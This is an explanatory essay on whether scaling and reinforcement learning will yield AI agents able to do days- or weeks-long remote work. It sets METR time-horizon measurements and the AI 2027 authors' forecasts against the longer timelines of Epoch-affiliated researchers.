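# Will scaling and reinforcement learning produce AI agents that can do remote work over days and weeks?

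## What long-horizon agency is and who disagrees about it

Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps that depend on one another, in work that would take a person days or weeks. Most remote work, meaning paid work that someone can do entirely through a computer, requires some of this ability. AI agents, which are AI models set up to act on a computer as well as answer questions, already do many parts of this work. Forecasters disagree about how soon more computing power and training will let agents do whole jobs, and their estimates have differed by decades.

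A museum might hire a freelance data engineer for two weeks to move 40,000 membership records from an old database to a new one before the renewal letters go out. On the first day the engineer exports the records. By the third day it is clear that about 2,000 members appear twice. The engineer merges records that share an email address, finds that this combines married couples, undoes it, and tries matching names and birth dates instead. On the sixth day the engineer needs to know whether lapsed life members still get a letter. That isn't recorded in any file, and the membership manager, who knows, is away until Thursday, so the engineer works on something else. On the eighth day the new total is 212 short of the finance department's count because of a date format chosen on the second day, and the engineer has to redo everything that depended on it.

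No single step in this job is hard, and a competent programmer could do most of them in an hour or two. The job takes two weeks because the steps depend on one another. The engineer has to keep the renewal letters in mind while working on date formats, remember in the second week that merging on email failed in the first, distrust a total that looks plausible, and know whom to ask. Someone also has to decide when the work is done, since no program will report it. When Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced in *Mechanize, Inc* a start-up to automate ordinary jobs, they gave a similar list: long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordination with other people, and new priorities when obstacles and interruptions arise.

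A long task is different from a large amount of work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running page of measurements, that many people could solve a thousand one-hour maths problems in parallel, so the problems do not make a thousand-hour task. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

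Agents have had trouble with exactly these demands. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined failed runs by two older OpenAI models. In 12 of its 31 failures, a version of GPT-4 repeated actions that did not work. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in 16, against 8 for GPT-4. The two sets are not quite comparable, because o1 succeeded at more tasks and so its failures were on harder ones.

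### How agents learn and act

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a model, which is a large neural network, to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text and other data. After each prediction, the training program compares the model's guess with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer a little more probable, so the model gets feedback on every word. By learning to predict well, it picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, but at this stage it has not practised carrying out a job. More computing power and better algorithms both improve the result. Forecasters often combine the two as effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

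Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. Developers might give it a broken program and let it try sixty repairs, of which five work. The training program then makes the actions in those five attempts more likely and moves on to the next broken program. The model needs a score for each attempt, but no human example to copy. The score often comes only at the end, though, as a single number for everything the agent did. That is tolerable for a ten-minute repair, but after two weeks of work on the museum's records, a poor score would hardly show whether the agent first went wrong with the emails or with the dates.

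RL needs many scores, so it works most easily on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check automatically. A maths problem with a known answer is verifiable, and so is a bug fix that has to pass a set of tests. Much of the museum job consists of messy tasks, which have unclear goals, missing context, other people involved or no quick feedback. Anything a program can grade can also serve as practice for RL, as one of Kwa's team points out in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026). A test made of gradable tasks therefore tends to resemble what models have practised. To avoid overstating real-world ability altogether, the testers would have to build more realistic settings than the AI companies use in training, which is hard.

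A trained model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step, until the model signals that the task is finished or the budget runs out. The scaffold may also keep notes, because the record of a two-week job can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. Kwa and colleagues count the model and the scaffold together as the agent. Before measuring an agent, METR tries it on a small set of practice tasks and adjusts the scaffold, so that a capable model does not fail for a spurious reason.

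### The time horizon

METR measures the length of task an agent can manage by its time horizon. This is the task length at which the agent's chance of success, estimated from a fitted curve, equals a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task.

To measure how long each task takes a person, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable human time, it uses an estimate. One of the shortest tasks that Kwa and colleagues describe, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes three seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. An agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt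 counts as a pass or a fail.

METR fits a separate logistic curve to each agent's results. With *p* for the chance of success and *t* for the human time, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely and rises as success becomes more likely. Each doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds by *b*. If *t* is in hours, *a* is the log-odds of success on a one-hour task.

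An invented agent might have fitted values of *a* = 1.386 and *b* = 0.693. At the 50% horizon, the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂ *t* = 1.386 / 0.693 = 2, and *t* is 2², or 4 hours. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the left side is the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Then 1.386 = 1.386 − 0.693 log₂ *t*, so log₂ *t* is zero and the 80% horizon is 1 hour. The same agent would have about a 5% chance on a job of 80 working hours like the museum's, but that figure is an extrapolation because METR's tasks stop at 30 hours.

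METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve in a slightly different form, with the 50% horizon *h* in place of *a* and a slope *β*, equal to *b* / ln 2, in place of *b*. The 80% horizon is then

$$h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the example, *β* is 1, so the agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 4-hour 50% horizon, or 1 hour. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 2 would have an 80% horizon of 2 hours, because its success rate changes more sharply with task length. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the agent in the example is close to the real ones.

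The curve has only two parameters, so a change at one end moves the other. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. No result got worse, but the fitted 50% horizon fell by a quarter and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, because the few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

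The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how many hours it takes a person, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in a few hours. Running for a long time also doesn't imply a long horizon, since an agent may run all night and produce nothing useful.

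The time horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that an agent can do. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, so the human times are those of a newcomer or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project can be much quicker. On problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. An eight-hour horizon may therefore correspond to much less than a day of an experienced employee's work. METR's tasks also involve no back-and-forth with a person, so they have no equivalent of the museum's membership manager. And a 50% chance of success is often too low to delegate a task. According to METR's account of the limitations, some work has to succeed at least 98% of the time to be worth automating, particularly where mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

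### The two groups

Forecasters already disagreed in November 2023, when *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, gave three median forecasts of when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, expected this in 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 13, and Ege Erdil of the research organisation Epoch AI in 40.

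In the comments on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo later described a possible bet with Erdil. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, had ideas for machine-learning experiments and wanted to know when AI assistants could replace the engineers needed to build and run most of them. By his account, he thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it would probably not happen within 15. Another commenter proposed a week-long software project as a test, and argued that language models lacked long-term memory and a way of doing exploratory work. Kokotajlo agreed that AI would need both, but thought progress on them was already visible.

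Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, as *Introducing AI 2027* recounts. The nonprofit is funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Its researchers include Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who previously worked on AI safety research and advocacy; and Romeo Dean, who studies the production and use of AI chips. Kokotajlo and these three helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over most AI research within a few years. They are the chief short-timeline authors, meaning writers who expect AI to automate most remote or research work within a few years. METR's measure has been central to their forecasts. The project's original model used coding time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

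The researchers on the other side have worked at Epoch AI. Epoch said in its founding announcement that its purpose was to investigate trends in machine learning and forecast AI with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. Tamay Besiroglu was one of its seven founders, and Erdil and Matthew Barnett worked there as researchers. On 17 April 2025 the three announced Mechanize, the start-up mentioned above. Six days later, Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch and that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so".

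Neither Epoch nor the group of people who have left it holds a single view. *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation between Erdil and Barnett, acknowledges in its introduction that forecasts differ substantially within Epoch's research team. Erdil's median date for several years of economic growth above 5% was about 35 years away, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away. Barnett thought their views were near opposite ends of the range at Epoch, and they later founded a company together. The label "Epoch-affiliated researchers" therefore refers only to where people have worked, though several of them think agency has lagged behind skills such as mathematics and programming.

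Nor do the groups divide over whether RL is useful. When they announced Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues wrote that the models of the day "can't execute long-term plans without going off the rails", and their proposed remedy was RL in simulated workplaces. The dispute is over how much training, of what kind, the missing abilities require, and how soon it will work. It comes down to these questions:

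1. Can training on short tasks, with a little on long ones, produce agents that handle work lasting days? Under what the 2023 dialogue calls the horizon-length hypothesis, slower feedback makes a skill much more expensive to learn. Balancing a broom gives feedback in under a second, and running a company gives it over months or years.
2. Do agents keep to a goal and recover from their errors as a run gets longer, or do small mistakes pile up?
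3. How much does the growth in measured time horizons show about long work, when the tasks are cleaner than most jobs?
4. Will the time horizon grow superexponentially, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before?
5. How well do agents do the projects for which clients pay remote professionals?
6. How much of their own engineering and research can AI companies hand over to agents, and does success there carry over to other jobs?

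## The case that continued scaling will produce long-horizon agents

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, predicted that AI companies would have something like a "drop-in remote worker" by the end of 2027. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he described an agent that joins a company, learns how it works as a new employee would, messages its colleagues, and works on its own for weeks to finish a large project. Employers could add it to their staff without reorganising the work around it. He thought it could do basically any job people do remotely, including AI research.

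### Aschenbrenner's argument and how it has fared

Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power behind the leading models had been growing a little over threefold a year, and that better algorithms had added a similar gain each year. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 was a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute, close to the increase between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and he expected another improvement of that size.

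Aschenbrenner argued that more compute alone would produce only a cleverer chatbot. A remote worker would also require "unhobbling", his word for removing the obvious handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. His evidence included METR's tests of agents built on GPT-4. The model succeeded at 5% of the tasks after pretraining alone, 20% in the form OpenAI released, and nearly 40% with further training, better tools and a better scaffold.

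He saw three handicaps that still had to be removed. GPT-4 had no information about the company it was working for, it couldn't use a computer the way a person does, and it could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words).

To show how much the last handicap mattered, Aschenbrenner converted tokens into working time. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week comes to 100 × 60 × 40 = 240,000 tokens. A few hundred tokens are a few minutes' thought, while the museum's two-week migration would take nearly half a million. He suggested that "a small amount of RL" might teach a model to check its work, make plans and try other approaches on tasks that long. In the board game Hex, Jones had found in 2021 that using about 16 times more computing during play made up for using 10 times less in training. If language models behaved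 similarly, going from minutes to months of thought would be worth roughly a thousandfold increase in pretraining. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, and it is much harder to tell whether another day's thought has improved a museum's records.

In a footnote to the same chapter, however, Aschenbrenner wrote that the internet has hardly any records of everything a person thought and did during a month-long project, so pretraining gives a model little chance to learn how to do such work. He concluded that the skill would need "a new kind of training", so he was not arguing that larger pretraining runs would be enough. He also allowed that companies might run out of training data, or that unhobbling might stall and leave only expert chatbots.

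By late 2026 much of this had come true in software, but less elsewhere. Agents can now work for much longer. In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the host put METR's latest 50% time horizon at 14 hours. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described the same change in software engineering in the title of a 2026 post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, but much of what remote workers do is not easy to verify.

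Agents that operate a computer also exist, but they took longer to catch on. OpenAI released one in July 2025 and advertised it with a demonstration of booking a trip. Such assistants struggled to find wide use that year, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Getting an agent to learn a particular job is the least settled of the three. In December 2025, Kokotajlo still counted learning from experience among the few limitations that might really hold AI back. The drop-in remote worker has not arrived, though the date Aschenbrenner gave for it is still a year away.

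### The premises

Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion in 2024 while planning *AI 2027*. Lifland recalled on AXRP that Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at nearly everything except long-horizon agency, that companies had not yet scaled up training for it very much, and that a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. Among the skills long-horizon agency requires, Lifland singled out reliably noticing and correcting mistakes, breaking down problems, and judging whether an approach is working and switching when it isn't.

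Put together with Aschenbrenner's essay and the scenario, the argument runs as follows. Its first three premises concern remote work in general:

1. Models already have most of the knowledge and reasoning that remote jobs require. What they mainly lack is long-horizon agency.
2. Companies have only begun to train for it, so a few more orders of magnitude of training, with better memory and tools, could supply it.
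3. Planning and error correction are general skills. An agent that acquires them on some tasks can use them on longer tasks and on tasks of other kinds.

The next two concern only coding and AI research:

4. AI companies gain most from automating their own work, and programs can check much of it, so agents will become good enough to take over that work first.
5. Those agents will speed up AI research, partly by building the environments in which later agents train.

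The last premise leads from research back to remote work:

6. Faster research will remove the remaining weaknesses, and the resulting AI will be able to do essentially any job done at a computer.

An AI company could therefore build a general remote worker in two ways. It could train agents on many kinds of long tasks until they can do ordinary jobs, or it could automate its own research first. Aschenbrenner thought automating research would be enough, because millions of automated researchers could then solve the remaining problems. Someone who doubts that programming skill carries over to work such as managing a museum's correspondence could still think the second way would work.

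### The agents of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), which the blogger Scott Alexander helped write, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through several generations of agents. When it came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, although their median dates were somewhat later.

In the AI 2027 scenario, agents in mid-2025 can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they bungle too many tasks to become popular. Coding agents do better and sometimes save a programmer days of work. OpenBrain's Agent-1, in use by early 2026, speeds up the company's progress on algorithms by 50%. It knows practically every programming language but does badly at even simple long-horizon tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. AI 2027 compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". It is still useful because a person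 can usually split a day's work into smaller tasks.

In January 2027, OpenBrain tries to fix this weakness with Agent-2. It pays people billions of dollars to record themselves working on long tasks, which supplies the kind of data that Aschenbrenner found missing from the internet. It also trains Agent-2 almost continuously with RL on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks, updating the model every day.

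AlphaGo, the first program to beat the world's best Go players, is a precedent for combining the two methods. It learned first from expert human games and then from millions of games against itself. Aschenbrenner called finding an equivalent of the second step for language models a key research problem. But a game of Go ends with a winner, so AlphaGo always had a reliable score to learn from.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a model called Agent-3 has a better memory by March 2027. An ordinary model carries its reasoning forward as text, one token at a time. If it chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can convey at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, while the model's internal state at each step consists of thousands of numbers. Agent-3 feeds those numbers back into itself and stores its long-term memories in a similar form. *AI 2027* compares a model without this ability to someone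 with short-term memory loss, who has to write everything down to know what is going on a few minutes later. It reports no known use of the method in leading companies' best models in 2025, and suggests that the gain was probably still too small to justify slower training.

OpenBrain also trains Agent-3 by iterated distillation and amplification. In amplification, the company uses far more compute than usual on each problem, by letting the model think longer, use tools or consult copies of itself, and keeps only the best results. In distillation, it trains the model to reach those results quickly and with less compute. The company then repeats both steps with the improved model, which gradually learns to do in a single step what once took long deliberation.

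The method needs a way to pick out the best results. Programs can do this for mathematics and code, where early versions of the method had already worked. For other work, the scenario assumes that by 2027 models can judge subjective qualities, such as how good a report is, well enough. Whether this kind of training can extend to remote work in general depends heavily on that assumption, because a model that can't tell correct membership records from plausible but incorrect ones would reward both.

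In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman coder. The copies equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but they speed up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only fourfold, because experiments still take time and extra programming brings diminishing returns. OpenBrain then uses the copies to build training environments for the tasks Agent-3 does badly. In one environment, a thousand copies work together on a research problem with a few hundred specialised chips, and they score higher for more impressive results. By the end of 2027, AI in the scenario surpasses people at every task.

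Lifland and Kokotajlo have checked the early part of their scenario against events. In February 2026, they estimated that progress on the quantities they had forecast was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. For example, the best score on a well-known test of software repairs was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, including growing autonomy in coding agents and a slow start for personal assistants. Descriptive predictions are easier to grade generously than numerical ones, however. The agents trained for long tasks also appear only in the scenario's 2027 chapters.

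### Why coding and AI research come first

In the scenario, OpenBrain concentrates on AI research because it is racing American rivals and a Chinese company, and every part of the research it automates helps it build the next model sooner. Code also suits RL because much of it is verifiable. On AXRP, Lifland added that forecasters should predict the date of coding automation first, because other abilities might follow within months or a year once AI automates AI research.

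Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) used the trend in METR's time horizons to predict the automation of coding, but that trend doesn't show how long a time horizon is enough. In April 2026, their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed to automate a company's coding from three years to one, because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. By August, the three were looking for other methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding.

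Coding is also only part of research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the AI Futures Project's revised forecasting model, separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. In the scenario, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at engineering experiments, but its research taste is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. Even after Agent-3 takes over the coding, people stay on for their taste, which has proved hard to train into AIs because feedback is slow and data are scarce. The same problems make it hard to train agents for long remote jobs. A company that automates its research first still has to overcome them for one kind of work, though it has superhuman programmers to help.

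### Why training might supply what is missing

Kokotajlo is confident largely because he sees in the history of deep learning "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". Aschenbrenner gave the example of MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. When it appeared in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and its creators doubted that simply making models larger would be a practical way to do much better. A year later the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%.

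This is good evidence against declaring an ability permanently out of reach, but weaker evidence that scale alone will produce it. The gains in mathematics came partly from new methods, such as letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Authors who predict short timelines count such methods as part of the trend and expect more of them. Answers to mathematics problems can also be checked, so the success of training there is weaker evidence about work whose quality may not be apparent for two weeks.

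In the December 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible limitations were in continual learning (continuing to learn on the job) and data efficiency (learning from few examples). A new employee needs both to learn how a particular office does things. He thought human-level ability in each might be only a few years away, but said he didn't know.

Lifland gives the fullest defence of the third premise, that agency is a general skill. He argued on AXRP that an agent that gets better at noticing errors improves at many kinds of task and at many steps within each long task, so tasks with the most steps should benefit most. The museum's engineer, who distrusts a plausible total, is using a habit that a programmer might learn from an hour of debugging. Lifland uses the same idea to argue for superexponential growth in time horizons, though he admits that he has struggled to state it in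 a formally sound way.

But parts of the museum job don't come up in an hour of debugging. The engineer has to apply one week's lessons in the next, and find other work while the membership manager is away. Practice on short tasks could improve an agent's judgement on each day of the job without teaching it to connect one day's work to the next. Even *AI 2027* does not rely on short tasks alone to solve this problem. In its scenario, Agent-2 also trains on recorded human work, and Agent-3 has a memory.

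The commercial incentive is the least controversial part of the case. An AI worker that any employer could hire would be worth a great deal, and Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to spend billions of dollars on overcoming the obstacles. Mechanize also aims to build such workers, although its founders expected slower progress. People will try hard to build these agents, which is some reason to expect progress, but it isn't evidence of how much training the job will take.

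Coding agents could make RL environments cheaper to build. Every environment needs tasks, software for the agent to use and a way of scoring the result, and skilled programmers now spend much time on all of these. If agents write the software, a company can build environments for many more kinds of work. Agents would find it easiest to build environments with clear scores. Faster programming helps less with messy tasks, where the hard part is knowing what should count as a good result.

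Neither Aschenbrenner nor Lifland expects the present growth in computing power and research staff to last. Aschenbrenner forecast that effective compute would grow by more than ten orders of magnitude during the 2020s, then much more slowly after the early 2030s, when spending on chips would approach the most that companies and economies can afford. The missing ability should therefore arrive soon if it requires only a few more orders of magnitude, but could take a long time if it requires many more. For this reason, he put much of his probability on its arriving this decade.

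### The AI Futures Project's position in November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Among many factors, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic influenced them most. They wrote that if this estimate is right, the acceleration from AI is five months ahead of that in *AI 2027*. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

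METR presented AI's share of the acceleration as a guess. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR also judged that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but left the specific evidence for this out of the public version of its report. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) agreed that forecasts should become shorter, but put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

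METR's estimate concerns AI research at one company. The forecast for white-collar work also depends on the sixth premise, that success in research will spread to every other job. The December 2025 forecast calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

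## The case that long-horizon agency lags far behind other abilities

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave much later dates in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil expected a drop-in remote worker, meaning an AI that could do literally everything a person can do remotely, around 2045. Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) still gave full automation of remote work a 30% chance within ten years. But both thought the models of 2025 were missing much more than Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo believed, and that supplying what was missing would be expensive.

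Put in order, their claims are:

1. Evolution spent far longer refining perception, movement and the pursuit of goals than abstract reasoning, so the older skills are harder to reproduce in a machine.
2. AI models learn less efficiently than people and make up for it with far more data, so they are strongest where data are plentiful.
3. Few data exist on what people do over weeks of real work.
4. Each major new ability has taken roughly a thousandfold increase in training compute, and remote work requires several more abilities.
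5. Training compute can grow perhaps another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before it takes up a sizeable share of the world's output.

### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This passage, quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, gave the paradox its name. Moravec thought perception and movement were harder because they had been evolving for longer.

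Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, added arithmetic to this explanation. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. Erdil put the human genome at 400 megabytes, though three billion letters at two bits each would make 750 megabytes. Either size is far too small to hold the knowledge in an adult brain, so evolution must instead have improved the brain's structure and its way of learning.

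Erdil estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second and that a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds by age 30, so learning to be an adult takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI models of 2024 already used at least that much compute, and far more data. If they had learned as efficiently as a brain, they would have been superhuman, so the brain must have better methods for some things. Erdil expected those methods to underlie skills that are both ancient and valuable for survival, such as seeing and moving.

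These skills feel easy because almost everyone has them. As a rough yardstick, Erdil proposed looking at how much the best people outperform the typical person after equal training. The wider the gap, the less evolution has refined the skill, and the sooner AI should take it over. He expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, digital art and parts of senior management, and to automate plumbing, surgery and car repair later.

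Nearly everything on the early list is remote work, so the 2024 essay by itself gives little reason to expect a delay of decades. Erdil made the connection to long-horizon agency in the interview, where he argued that animals already have many of the abilities a good worker needs, including pursuing long-term goals.

Patel used the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. No animal can book a flight, he said, and a lion that stalks gazelles would not switch to lizards if someone put it in the Sahara. He argued that people differ from other animals because they can make a plan for an unfamiliar place and carry it out. If that ability is recent, Moravec's reasoning implies that AI should acquire it quickly. Erdil replied that the genome has too little room to store a lion's hunting methods, and that people owe their advantage largely to language and culture, which let them learn from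 one another. He thought a person in the desert without relevant experience would do only slightly better than the lion.

The museum's engineer needs both persistence and the ability to plan and run large projects, and Erdil's own yardstick gives different results for the two. Almost any employed adult can keep a two-week job in mind, which suggests that persistence is an old skill and hard to reproduce. But people differ enormously in how well they plan and run large projects, which is why Erdil put parts of senior management on the early list.

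Results in software have since weakened the claim about persistence. Redwood Research found that AIs can now often do massive programming tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas, and it forecast a 50% time horizon of years to decades on such tasks by the end of 2026. Months' worth of programming requires some ability to keep to a goal. If humans' evolutionary head start were the main obstacle, it should hold agents back in software too. The results fit better with the claim that agents do well wherever they have had plenty of practice with reliable scoring.

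Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who also doubts predictions of imminent superintelligence, rejects the paradox. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), he regards it more as a statement of what AI technologists value than as a fact. If he is right, the paradox can't support a forecast in either direction, and both Patel's and Erdil's versions fail.

### Knowing how and doing

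Erdil's best example of the shortage of data was Anthropic's model Claude playing *Pokémon Red* in early 2025. The internet has plenty of advice about this old video game. Erdil said that a player stuck in a cave called Mount Moon could probably have asked Claude for directions and received a decent answer, yet Claude itself got stuck there for 48 hours. When Patel suggested that Claude only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, Erdil asked whether that was easy.

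A model can learn from a written guide what to do in a cave, but not how to notice on the fortieth attempt that it is walking in circles. Records of most professional work have the same gap. Aschenbrenner also noticed this gap, but he thought a modest amount of new training might make up for it, and Erdil and Besiroglu did not.

Patel also mentioned StarCraft, a strategy game AI had already learned to win, as an example of pursuing a goal over a meaningful period. Erdil answered that a system trained to act in one narrow setting is far from having a general ability to act. He and Besiroglu proposed a harder test, in which an AI would download a game released after its training ended, for which no guides existed, and play it to the end. Besiroglu said success would change his mind substantially. Agent-1 fails a similar test in *AI 2027*.

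### How much compute is missing

In the interview, Besiroglu estimated how far AI had to go by counting the big abilities it had already gained. The compute used to train the largest models had grown by 9 or 10 orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the deep-learning boom in 2012. Over that period he counted three new abilities, in playing complex games, in using language, and in abstract reasoning with code and mathematics. That was "one every three orders of magnitude of compute scaling". For remote work, he suggested, AI might still need "coherence over very long horizons", agency and autonomy, and a full understanding of images, sound and other media. He thought compute could grow by about three or four more orders of magnitude before chips, power stations and data centres took up a non-trivial fraction of world output.

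Taking the upper end of what remained, the sum is

$$3\ \text{abilities} \times 3\ \text{orders of magnitude} - 4\ \text{available} = 5\ \text{orders of magnitude short}$$

The remaining growth would be enough for one of the three abilities. Better algorithms or a much larger economy would have to make up a shortfall of at least 100,000-fold. Even if growth continued at its average pace since 2012, nine more orders of magnitude would take about 12 years.

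The estimate depends on how many abilities are missing. Coherence over long horizons and agency could easily be one ability, in which case six orders of magnitude would be enough and the shortfall would be a hundredfold. The figure of three orders of magnitude per ability also comes from three cases that Besiroglu picked in hindsight, and he qualified each missing ability with a "maybe".

Patel objected that the latest abilities had required little extra compute. Turning a pretrained model into a chatbot took about 1% more, and reasoning had so far taken only a small fraction of the total. An agent that can use a computer for days might need just as little. Besiroglu answered that reasoning seemed easy to add only because so much was already in place. In 2015 a developer would first have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text and a much more efficient way of running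 the model. He expected agency to look simple in retrospect too, after years of work on whatever it turns out to depend on. Erdil pointed to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch. It had also seemed close to something general, but the approach did not work well when researchers tried it on mathematics and other subjects.

Both descriptions of reasoning are correct, since the last step took few resources but the earlier ones took many. Forecasting agency the same way would require knowing in advance how many of the steps towards it developers have already taken, which counting past abilities can't show. To estimate the remaining distance, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project infer the effective compute needed to automate coding from AI's revenue and from how much AI speeds up research. Those quantities change as agents improve, so forecasters can at least use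 them to correct the forecast, though it covers coding and not every remote job.

### How much compute the workers would use

Erdil also argued that agents able to do all remote work might at first need as much compute to run, once trained, as the brains they replaced. He expected AI's advantage in speed and cost to shrink as it took on harder work. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, was less than ten times faster.

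Erdil then projected the price of computing forward 20 years. At 3 × 10²⁰ operations per dollar and $10 trillion a year, the world could buy

$$\frac{(3\times10^{20})\times10^{13}}{3.15\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}}\approx 10^{26}\ \text{operations per second}$$

Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ operations a second come to 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, so the data centres would have about twelve times the capacity of all human brains. Erdil thought this was a sensible point at which to expect AI's work to become more economically important than people's.

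The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. Erdil estimates that NVIDIA's data-centre chips together performed 4 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2024, one two-thousandth of the figure for all brains. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites Epoch data showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, a two-thousandfold increase would take 11 doublings, or a little over six years, and be complete in 2031.

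Erdil also began with the brains of people who do remote work but ended up counting everybody's. If one person in ten works remotely for 40 of the week's 168 hours, counting only those working hours makes the threshold about 42 times lower, and the same growth reaches it in 2028. Neither date is a forecast of when AI will be able to do remote work, because having enough chips to run AI workers doesn't help if nobody knows how to train them. The growth may also slow, as Erdil and Besiroglu expected. But the 20-year figure comes much more from their assumptions about growth and about which brains to count than from anything known about agents.

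Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in 1999 and got 2029, according to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He estimated that a single brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second and applied Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of chips.

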